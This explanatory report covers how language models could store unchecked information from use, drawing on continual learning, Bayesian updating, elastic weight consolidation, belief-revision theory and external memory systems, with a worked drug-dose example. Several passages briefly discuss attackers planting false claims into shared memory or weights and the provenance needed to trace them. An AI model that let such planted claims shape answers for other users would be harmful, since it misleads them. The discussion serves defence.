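# How language models could combine unreliable new information from use with what they learned in training

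## What a model learns in training and what it is told in use

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next. Most of what it can state about the world comes from training on trillions of tokens. In use, it also receives information that was not in that text, such as a user's correction, a new document or a workplace rule. Such information often comes from a single person, and nobody has checked it. Researchers disagree about where to store it and what test it should pass before it becomes permanent.

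In this report, "pretrained knowledge" means the information a model can output or use because of its original training. A "test-time update" is any change to a model's weights or stored memory caused by information it receives during use.

### Weights, context and the ways of changing a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units it feeds. Training starts from random values and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program computes a loss L, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together and η sets the step size. Each fact the model learns depends on many weights, which are also used for many other facts.

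The context window is the text a model can work with at one time. OpenAI's developer guide defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including input, output and reasoning tokens. Text in the window affects the answer without changing the model's weights.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of texts, with the same update rule. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a way to do this while training far fewer numbers. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, the developer trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

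Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Both can be the same model, one copy with a document in its context and the other without it. Training the second copy to reproduce the first's outputs can put the document's content into its weights.

### Why most models forget a conversation

Each text request to a model through OpenAI's interface is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's guide. A chat seems continuous because the application, or a service around the model, resends the earlier turns with every new message. Once it stops doing so, the model retains nothing of the conversation. Products with a "memory" feature get around this by storing user information or summaries separately and adding the relevant parts to a new conversation, as *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) explains.

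A deployed model's weights stay frozen, so telling it that it did a good job does not change them. Transformer counts this as a protection for now. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could make the model racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users could erase its original training.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, describes experimental exceptions, systems that write information from use into stored state or into the weights so that it influences later behaviour. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, a 2026 paper, describes a temporary version. The system trains a small subset of the weights, the "fast weights" φ, on the text of the conversation with the ordinary next-token loss, and keeps all other weights fixed. It then removes the text from the input, and the model answers using the altered weights. When the conversation ends, the system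 restores the original model by resetting φ to its starting value.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) points out that an agent can use experience in its context on the very next task, without the training needed to change its weights, but that different experiences compete for room in the context window and increase the compute needed for each answer. In the paper's benchmarks, context alone gave the largest average gain of any single method, and combining context with reinforcement learning on the weights gave a larger gain.

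### Two kinds of knowledge compared

| | Training data | A statement in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Billions of documents | Usually one person or document |
| Filtering | Automatic, document by document | Usually none |
| Repetition | Well-known facts recur in many documents | Often a single mention |
| Independence | Mixed, since documents copy one another | One observation, however often the user repeats it |
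| Age | Months or years | Possibly today's |
| Range | Mostly written for any reader | Perhaps true for one user or one workplace |

The first column covers a very large amount of text. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, its developers cleaned 99 snapshots of the web and removed duplicates, which left about 6.4 billion documents with more than 3.5 trillion words. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, was trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens that included web pages, academic PDFs and code.

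Filtering on this scale is cruder than fact-checking. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to score each document on qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence, grammar and density of information, then keeping the documents with high combined scores. A fluent, dense page with one wrong number can pass such a filter. Removing duplicates catches near-copies, but ten articles that each reword the same press release can all survive, even though they amount to one source.

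A model is much more likely to retain a fact that its training data repeats often. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on a copy of Wikipedia annotated to show where each person, place or organisation appeared. On one set of factual questions, the models answered 7.4% correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the data. A model may retain very little of a fact that appears only once or twice.

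Users can have information that is newer than the training data or that the data don't cover. The web data used to train *JoyAI-LLM Flash* stop at October 2025, so the model was already half a year out of date when it was released in April 2026. A user's unchecked remark may be the only evidence the model ever gets about something that changed in those months, or about a fact that holds only inside one building.

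### A dose that fell by half last month

Suppose reference works have long listed a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg a day, and a user tells a model that the maximum was halved last month. How the model should treat that statement depends on which of four situations led to it.

If the 20 mg limit is true and newer than the training data, it should be saved with its date in a lasting store that serves every user. The old limit should be kept as history, since a doctor reading last year's charts needs to know that 40 mg was allowed then. Anything that depends on the limit, such as the advice on what counts as an overdose, also has to be updated.

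The user may instead be mistaken. Perhaps the lower limit applies only to patients with poor kidney function, or to a different drug with a similar name. In that case, the system should not keep the statement as a fact after the conversation ends. A record that someone made the claim may still be worth keeping, because a second report from an unconnected hospital would make it more credible, and a system that had discarded the first report could not consider the two together.

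The statement may also be true only in one hospital, whose pharmacy committee adopted a stricter rule. The rule is lasting but applies only there. The hospital's staff need it in every conversation, but a patient elsewhere who was given it as the general rule might take half the dose he needs. The system could keep the rule in a record under the hospital's account, or in an adapter that it loads only for that hospital's requests. Shared weights are the wrong place for it unless the model reliably links the rule to that hospital.

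Finally, somebody may have planted the claim. No part of a planted claim should reach a store that informs answers to other users. The system should still keep the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and when, because the attacker may well have tried to plant others under different names, and developers can only remove those claims if they can trace them.

All four cases can arrive as the same sentence, and the system has to handle it before anyone knows which case it is. That is a reason to value stores whose changes are easy to undo. An operator can delete a database record or reset fast weights, but a change to shared weights soon mixes with the effects of later training. This uncertainty is also why many proposals include promotion, which moves a claim from provisional to lasting use only after it has passed a test.

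### Interference, and the trade-off between stability and plasticity

Writing statements straight into the weights can also damage knowledge that has nothing to do with the drug. Damage to existing knowledge from learning something new is called interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes it and gives the figures.

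McCloskey and Cohen first trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums involving two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget some of the first, but gradually. The sudden, near-total loss in networks became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

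The update rule above shows why this happens. During the second phase, the loss measures only errors on the twos, so nothing keeps the weights near values that also suit the ones. French traces the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to new examples. The order of training mattered too. In a companion experiment with word lists, McCloskey and Cohen found that a network that practised both lists together learned both.

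Networks have since grown by many orders of magnitude, and the effect is still there. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model of 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 single facts, much as a system might learn from its users' remarks. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. Their method adds a large bank of memory slots to the network and updates only the slots used much more for the new fact than for general text. With this method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on another small model, with more mixed results. Older abilities again held up, within about one point,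 but the model gained only 2.5 points on medical exam questions, less than with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

That pattern is the trade-off between plasticity, the capacity to take in new information, and stability, the capacity to keep what is already there. Lin and colleagues note that either extreme is easy to reach, since large and frequent updates to many weights favour learning, and a model that never changes forgets nothing. The cases of practical interest lie between these extremes.

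How much a model seems to have forgotten also depends on where forgetting is measured. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on sequences of classification tasks and took measurements at the output layer and in the internal representations. In the internal representations, better retention of old tasks went with smaller gains on new ones in all 150 combinations of model and measure (an average correlation of −0.74, though the combinations overlap and are far from 150 independent tests). At the output layer, the correlation was weak and its sign varied between models. Retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap between plain sequential fine-tuning and training on all tasks together. Much of the knowledge that seems erased is therefore still in the network, but the output layer no longer maps it to the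 right answers. Users still get wrong answers as a result, but some of the damage can be repaired.

The trade-off remains when new information is kept outside the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it moves to the external store, where a system that saves everything learns quickly but soon accumulates duplicates and contradictions, and where an outdated record can lead a model to ignore a correct update.

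### Credibility, confidence and support

Deciding what to store requires three quantities that are easily confused. Credibility is how likely a source's statement is to be true, judged from the source and the circumstances. A hospital pharmacist reading from a new label is more credible than an anonymous account, or than the same pharmacist recalling a conversation from last week. Confidence is the probability a model assigns, in words or in its internal numbers, to a claim or answer being right. Support is the number and independence of the observations behind a claim.

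Repeating a fact in training can raise a model's confidence in it without adding evidence. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a training batch for one fact consisted of 64 paraphrases of the same statement, which together count as a single observation. Twenty nurses who all read the same mistaken memo also count as one observation, as does an attacker with twenty accounts.

Confidence is unreliable even as a sign that learning has worked. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) warns that an update can make the new text more probable without enabling the model to produce the information when it answers freely. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a model with a billion weights trained on the same documents for 100 passes. Its fit to the text improved early and stayed good, but its recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed.

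Gottesman and colleagues found that the more firmly a model had associated two things in training, the harder it was to override the fact with a statement in the context. This helps if the user is wrong about the drug's dose, but if the dose really did change, the model is least likely to accept the correction for the drugs that people have written about most. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives one account of how much a single report should count against what the model learned in training.

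### The four views and what divides them

One view is that new statements should stay outside the weights, as dated records in external memory that the model reads when a question requires them. Another is that they should first enter fast, temporary memory, with some passing slowly into lasting weights, as in the brain's two memory systems. A third is that a single shared store is enough, because training can teach a model how much to trust each source. The fourth is that new information should be added by finding the weights behind a single fact, such as the 40 mg limit, and editing them directly.

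These views differ on four questions. Can a system rely on a model's confidence when deciding what to keep? Do models weigh a new claim by its evidence and source, or mainly by how often and how firmly people assert it? How does accepting one claim affect everything else in the weights? What happened when companies let deployed systems learn from their users?

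## How far one report should change a belief

Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree, provides a way to calculate exactly how far a report should change a belief once someone supplies the inputs, so it is a useful standard for judging the four views. A person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms for credences. The first is that credences in competing possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The second, conditionalization, is that after new evidence arrives, the new credence in a claim must equal the old credence in that claim given the evidence.

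### One report, four reports and any number of copies

Let H be the claim that the regulator halved the drug's maximum dose, and R the event that a user reports it. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H|R) = P(R|H)P(H)/P(R). The same formula holds for the claim being false, written ¬H. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(R):

P(H|R) / P(¬H|R) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(R|H) / P(R|¬H)]

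The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. The source's credibility enters the calculation through this ratio.

Suppose the chance of such a change, before the user said anything, was 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and that this kind of user makes the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 9. Multiplying the original odds by 9 gives 9 to 999, which is a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. The claim is about nine times as likely as it was before the report, but it is still almost certainly false.

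Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 9 again. Reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one person's report does not change the probability of another's. A copy of the first report repeats the claim whether it is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay unchanged. Most real cases fall between these two. If each later report has an even chance of being a copy of the first, the probability that it repeats the claim is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 when it is false, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

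| Reports | All independent | Later ones have an even chance of being copies | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 42% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 87% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

The same four reports, word for word, can therefore justify a probability of 87% or one of 0.9%, depending on where they came from. This is why provenance matters so much to any system that adds reports together.

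The source matters as much as the number of reports. If a hospital pharmacist would make this claim falsely only once in a thousand times, her likelihood ratio is 900, and her single report raises the probability to 47%, more than three ordinary users manage together. An attacker who would make the claim whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the attacker's report should not change the probability. A specific claim can also be stronger evidence. If a user is wrong 10% of the time but the errors are spread evenly over ten numbers, that user will falsely say "20 mg" only 1% of the time. Two such users who independently name that figure raise the probability to 89%. This calculation no longer holds if they have a common reason for the mistake, such as another drug with a similar name.

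The prior matters too. If the regulator had announced a review of the drug, a reasonable prior might be 1 in 20, and the same ordinary report would raise the probability to 32%. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) warn more generally that two rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so nobody can tell whether a model overreacted to a claim without knowing what else it took to be true.

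A language model may lack all of these inputs. The probability it gives to the token "20" measures how likely that token is to come next in text, including fictional or outdated text, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that the limit is 20 mg. The model can also express 80% confidence in two ways, by giving a token a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of the two to treat as its credence, if it has credences at all. A chat window also doesn't show whether two users read the same memo.

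### Why the number of observations has to be stored

A single probability doesn't indicate how much the next observation should change it. Suppose an operator is estimating how often each of two sources is right. Staff have checked three statements from a new hospital account, and all three were correct. They have also checked 1,000 entries in a commercial drug database, and 801 were correct.

The usual way to keep such a record is a Beta distribution, which needs two counts, a for correct and b for incorrect. Both start at 1, so the estimate a/(a + b) begins at 50%. The hospital account now has counts of 4 and 1, and the database has 802 and 200, so the estimate for each is 80%. If each source then makes one mistake, the hospital account's estimate falls to 4/6, or 67%, while the database's falls to 802/1,003, which still rounds to 80%. The operator was equally confident in both sources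 before the mistakes, but the database's estimate was based on far more evidence. A system that had stored only "80%" for each would have to treat them alike.

The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two possible answers, with one count for each. Hase and colleagues used it to define what a rational agent would believe after reading an artificial set of texts about people, schools and jobs. Every sentence counted as one observation. They then gave a new fact an explicit weight, either 1,000 observations or the smallest number that would raise its probability to 95%. Suppose nine sentences give the drug's limit as 40 mg, none gives 20 mg, and no other answer is possible. If each count starts at 1, the counts are now 10 and 1, and "20 mg" needs another 189 observations to reach 95%. If 99 sentences give 40 mg, it needs 1,899. Training a model until it reliably answers "20 mg" after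 one user's remark amounts to giving that remark a similar weight.

Counting sentences is safe only when they are independent, as they were in this experiment because the researchers drew them at random. Web pages often contain text copied from other pages, so the method would count the same evidence more than once.

Counts of sources also lose value with age if the fact can change. Thousands of pages listing 40 mg are excellent evidence of the limit when people wrote them, but very weak evidence about whether the regulator changed it last month. The prior of 1 in 1,000 in the dose example should therefore be based mainly on how often regulators change limits, not on the number of old pages.

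### The gain, or how big a step to take

For a measured quantity, the same reasoning gives the Kalman gain, which comes from an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Suppose the stored estimate m has an error variance P, and a new report z has an error variance R. The new estimate is

m + K(z − m)

where K, the gain, is the fraction of the gap that the estimate crosses. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P + K²R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the value that makes this smallest: K = P/(P + R).

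Suppose the stored figure for a drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, is 10 hours, and a report gives 14 hours with a typical error of 2 hours (R = 4). If the stored figure has a typical error of 0.2 hours (P = 0.04), the gain is about 0.01 and the estimate moves to 10.04 hours. If the stored figure also has a typical error of 2 hours, the gain is 0.5 and the estimate moves to 12 hours. If the stored figure's typical error is 2 hours but the report's is 10 hours, the estimate moves only to 10.15 hours.

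Each report reduces the variance P, because the estimate now rests on more evidence. Between reports the algorithm adds a little to P to allow for real change in the quantity, so a new report moves an old estimate more than a recent one. With the Beta counts, each new observation also matters less as evidence accumulates, but this method makes no allowance for change over time. When the counts add up to N, the next observation moves the estimate 1/(N + 1) of the way towards the observed value, which is one sixth for the hospital account and about one thousandth for the database.

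Ordinary training also has a step size, η. If a single weight θ is trained to match a value z and the loss is half the squared error, the update rule from the previous section becomes θ + η(z − θ), with η in place of the gain. But the developer sets η in advance, and it doesn't depend on how well supported the old value is or how credible the new one is. Many training programs adjust the step for each weight separately, but they use the recent size of that weight's gradients, which doesn't measure support either.

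### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to bring something like the gain inside a network. Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A and is about to learn task B from data D_B. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

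The second term on the right contains everything the network has learned about A, in the form of a probability for every possible setting of its weights. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_A,i, the value that weight i had after task A. Training on B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

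Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, F_i = E[(∂ log p(y|x,θ) / ∂θ_i)²], where x is an input, y is its correct output and E is the average over the data. F_i is large when a small change in the weight θ_i would greatly change the probability of the correct outputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

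The link with the Kalman gain is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose the new task alone would pull the weight to θ_B, and that its loss curves upwards around that point with steepness H. The total loss is then lowest at

θ_A + [H / (H + λF)] (θ_B − θ_A)

The fraction in brackets is a Kalman gain, where 1/(λF) is the uncertainty of the old value and 1/H is the uncertainty of the new one.

In their first test, the researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. When a penalty held every weight equally firmly near its old value, the network kept much more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many such tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. A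 harder test used sets of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 meant at least human level on all of them. Ordinary training never got the total above 1, while networks with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games. Those networks also had other help, including a separate short-term buffer of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game. The method is still in use, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes it as one approach to the continued training of large models.

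Elastic weight consolidation approximates Bayesian updating, but it has some serious gaps when the new information is a user's remark. It treats the weights one at a time, although a single fact depends on many of them together. F_i measures how strongly the old outputs depend on a weight, not how good the evidence for them was, so the method also protects falsehoods that the training data repeated often. The new loss L_B still treats the new data as correct. A developer could raise λ when the source is doubtful, but someone would first have to judge how reliable the source is.

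### What ordinary training does instead

Without such a penalty, the loss on its own determines what a new claim does to the model. To choose a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, z_j for each token j in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). If the token that actually comes next is t, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

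The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the probability the model gave the token. Training therefore raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p_t, so the claim the model least expected gets the largest push. The push is 0.999 if the model gave "20" a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 if it gave "20" a probability of 0.9.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds in Bayes' rule into addition, so each report adds an amount to the log-odds of the claim that depends on the source and not on the prior. An independent report from an ordinary user adds log 9, or about 2.2, while a report from an attacker or a copy of an earlier report adds 0. The cross-entropy gradient, by contrast, depends on the prior and is the same for every source.

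In a toy calculation of training on copies of one report, a model has only two possible tokens, "20" and "40", and starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for "20". Each training step applies the gradient directly to the two logits, with a step size of 1. Four steps on the same report raise the probability of "20" to 61%, whereas the Bayesian answer for four copies is 0.9%. A smaller step size would only delay the rise, because every repetition increases the probability until it is close to 1. In a real network, each step changes the weights, so it also changes the answers to other questions.

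This does not describe pretraining well, because pretraining mixes the old and new texts together. If 99 documents contain "40 mg" and one contains "20 mg" in the same context, their effects on the model balance when it gives "20" a probability of 1%, which is that number's share of the documents. Pretraining on a large mixture therefore works rather like counting, with the usual problem that copies count separately. This balance is lost when a developer trains on the new report alone, because the 99 older documents no longer offset its effect.

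The training loss has no term for a claim's source, but the words around the claim may identify it, and the model's probabilities depend on those words. A model could in principle learn to treat "according to the label" differently from "someone online told me", and the third view relies on that possibility. Hase and colleagues doubt that ordinary training teaches models to do this well, because the pretraining data and the human ratings that developers use afterwards are both fixed, so neither process requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. They also note that the standard tests for editing facts supply only a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source. Without information about the source, a likelihood ratio can't be worked out.

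### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Conditionalization assumes that the agent is certain about the evidence, even if she is uncertain about what it shows. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought this was often unrealistic. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the example of a woman listening to a recording of Shakespeare by an actor who must be either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Before the record plays, she thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, she is 90% sure that it is Gielgud, but she has no statement to conditionalize on, because she couldn't put into a sentence exactly what she heard that made her think so.

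Jeffrey's rule starts from the changed probabilities instead. If the possibilities E cover all the cases, p is the old probability and q the new one, then for any other claim H

q(H) = Σ_E q(E) p(H|E)

A language model might face a comparable case when it reads a photograph of a smudged label. Suppose it is 80% sure that the label gives the limit as 20 mg and 20% sure that it says 40 mg. Suppose also that a 30 mg dose has a 95% chance of needing medical attention if the limit is 20 mg and a 2% chance if it is 40 mg. The rule then gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 76%, so the model's doubt about the label carries over to its advice about the dose.

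The rule is correct only under a condition called rigidity, which requires p(H|E) to be the same before and after the evidence. If the label also carried a new warning about 30 mg doses, it would change the 95% and the 2%, and the formula would give the wrong answer. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) found in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that without rigidity the rule conflicts with their principle that an agent should make her credences as accurate as possible, and derived a different rule for such cases. Trpin (2019) argues in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* that the rule is not always safe even when rigidity holds, because some sequences of uncertain observations can lead an agent who follows it astray even when none of them is misleading.

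Jeffrey's rule also takes the new probability of E as given, so it doesn't determine how far a report should move that probability. If a system sets the probability to 90% after hearing each of three independent witnesses, it is still at 90% after the third, when it should be higher. The system usually doesn't need the rule for typed text, because it can be certain that the user wrote "20 mg" and conditionalize on that fact, using a likelihood ratio that reflects the user's reliability. The rule is more useful for images, speech and imperfect summaries of old conversations, provided that the system can assign a sensible probability to its own reading of them.

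### Accepting, refusing and withdrawing claims

Another tradition drops probabilities and asks which sentences an agent should accept. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published its central theory in 1985, and people call it AGM after their initials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences K that already contains all its own logical consequences. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences, contraction removes a sentence, and revision adds a sentence while removing whatever contradicts it. The standard way to revise K by a sentence p is

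K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To add a sentence p to its set of beliefs K, the agent first gives up enough of K that it no longer implies p is false, and then adds p. Suppose K contains "the maximum is 40 mg", "a drug has only one general maximum at a time" and "30 mg is within the limit", and the new sentence is "the maximum is 20 mg". The agent has to give up the third sentence and one of the first two. Gärdenfors proposed choosing by epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful a belief is in inquiry. General principles explain more than single facts, so the agent should keep the principle that there is only one maximum and drop the belief that it is 40 mg.

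AGM's Success postulate requires the revised set of beliefs to always contain the new sentence. The encyclopedia's entry calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. It would be a bad rule for a system that learns from users. It gives the right result when the dose really did change, but it would also add the mistaken user's claim, the hospital's local rule and the attacker's planted claim to the system's general beliefs.

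The theory also assumes that beliefs form a logically closed set, which requires perfect reasoning that a language model may not have. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idealisation by treating the set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. If such a set contains a single contradiction, it contains every sentence in the language. A language model can be inconsistent in a much more ordinary way, answering "40 mg" to one wording of a question and "20 mg" to another. Jin and Thielscher, in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, showed that the AGM postulates, even with the usual additions for repeated revision, allow an agent to lose everything it has newly learned as soon as it accepts one fact that contradicts a current belief. They proposed an extra postulate to rule that out.

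*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) removes Success and adds a set C of credible sentences. If the new sentence is in C, the agent revises as in AGM. Otherwise, K doesn't change. One way to define C is to choose some core beliefs and exclude any sentence that contradicts them. In the paper's example, an agent refuses to believe that there is a living dinosaur in Australia. She also refuses the combined claim that there is a living dinosaur there and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time, although nothing she believes rules out the tree. A related method, selective revision, allows an agent to accept only part of what she is told. With the drug, that might mean accepting the lower limit only for the user's own hospital.

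*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility, at which the agent gives up the old belief but does not yet accept the new one. This seems the right response to three independent reports of the lower dose. If the probability that the limit is 20 mg is only 42%, it would be reckless for a system to tell patients that figure, and nearly as reckless to keep telling them the limit is 40 mg. It could say that reports conflict and refer them to the current label.

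Credibility-limited revision still has two weaknesses for this purpose. C is a set of sentences, so the rule treats a sentence the same way whether it comes from a pharmacist or an anonymous account, unless the system writes the source into the sentence. And because refusing a sentence leaves K unchanged, the rule refuses the second independent report for the same reason as the first, and the hundredth too. The Bayesian calculation would have passed 80% by the fourth. A system that uses a rule like this therefore needs a separate record of the claims it has refused to detect that evidence for them is building up.

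Accepted claims need records as well. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed a truth maintenance system that stored each belief with the reasons for it. When a reason failed, the program withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, unless other reasons still supported them. If the notice about the lower dose turned out to be forged, such a program would remove the 20 mg limit and the overdose advice derived from it. If a second, genuine notice also supported the limit, both would stay.

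An example in the Stanford entry shows why a list of someone's beliefs, without the reasons for them, is not enough to predict how new information will change them. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it.

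Doyle's method requires the reasons to be recorded in a form that a program can follow. A language model's weights combine the effects of billions of documents, with no record of which documents led to which answer. If a developer trains the model on the 20 mg limit and the notice turns out to be forged, the developer has no entry to delete and must train the model again, hoping that the overdose advice changes too.

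## The view that new information should stay outside the weights

External memory gives the developer an entry to delete. When a user reports that the drug's maximum dose is now 20 mg, the system writes a record of the report to a database and leaves the weights alone. When a later question concerns the drug, the system looks up the record and adds it to the context. A record might contain these fields:

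| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The maximum dose is 20 mg a day |
| Source | A nurse's account at one hospital, citing a memo |
| Date of the report | 3 October |
| Date the change took effect | September |
| Who may see it | Users at that hospital |
| Status | Unchecked |
| Records derived from it | Advice on what counts as an overdose |

An operator can correct this record without knowing anything about the network. If the regulator's label confirms the lower limit, she changes the status and opens the record to all users. If an attacker controlled the account, she can list and delete everything that came from it.

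*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that managing the trade-off between stability and plasticity does not strictly require changing the weights, because an external memory can take in feedback and resolve conflicts while the underlying model stays intact. Many developers also reach a model only through another company's interface and can't change its weights, so external memory is the only lasting update available to them.

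Deleting a record fully removes a claim only if the system has not already used that claim to write other records. The example therefore lists the overdose advice, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system stored each belief with its reasons. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply similar ideas to language models' memories. IMPACT-CYCLE keeps provenance logs, and when it corrects a claim, it also corrects the claims that depend on it. Kumiho applies the AGM rules for belief revision to records linked in a graph.

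### The argument that a long context is enough

A simpler alternative is to keep everything a model encounters during use in its context window. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sets out the argument for this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before criticising it. People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become useful. If those six months of experience fitted into the context window, a model could learn the job there without any change to its weights. Models need vastly more examples in training than people do, but developers do that training once and billions of sessions benefit from it. Learning within a session is what matters to users, and models have been getting better at it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* gives the argument some support, because it reports large gains from context alone.

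Patel doubts that this can scale. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. He argues that this cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. He also thinks that people learn partly by compressing what they take in, which helps them generalise, whereas a context window preserves it almost word for word. Finally, he estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and he objects that none of this work currently helps to improve the models, although he thinks the most valuable information appears only in deployment.

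The objection about waste is less persuasive for unchecked claims, because it holds only if what users tell a model is worth learning. Long contexts also keep related reports apart. If nurses at two unconnected hospitals report the drug's lower limit in separate conversations, each context contains only one report. A shared database can bring the two together. It also avoids much of the growth that worries Patel, since the system fetches only a few relevant records. But it doesn't answer his point about compression unless something turns the individual records into general lessons.

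### Hindsight and the separation of facts from opinions

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, built a detailed version of such a database. Their system, Hindsight, uses a language model to turn conversations into short narrative records, which it sorts into four collections. The world collection holds statements about the outside world, and the experience collection holds what the agent did or recommended. The opinion collection holds the agent's judgements, each with a date and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The observation collection holds neutral summaries of a person or thing, which the system rewrites when the facts behind them change.

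Each record also includes the dates between which the event took place and the date when someone mentioned it. With these dates, a system could answer both what the limit was last year and when it was told of the change. Hindsight searches for records in four ways at once: by meaning, by keyword, by links between records and by date. Each search produces a ranked list, and a record's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists it appears in. A record that comes first in one list and third in another scores 0.032, about twice as much as one that comes first in a single list. A second model then reorders the best candidates.

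On LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions about conversation histories of around 115,000 tokens, a model with 20 billion weights answered 39.0% correctly with the whole history in its context and 83.6% with Hindsight. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the whole history, although that figure comes from another company's report, where a different model graded the answers. These results count against the long-context argument for those two models, but both are much weaker than today's best.

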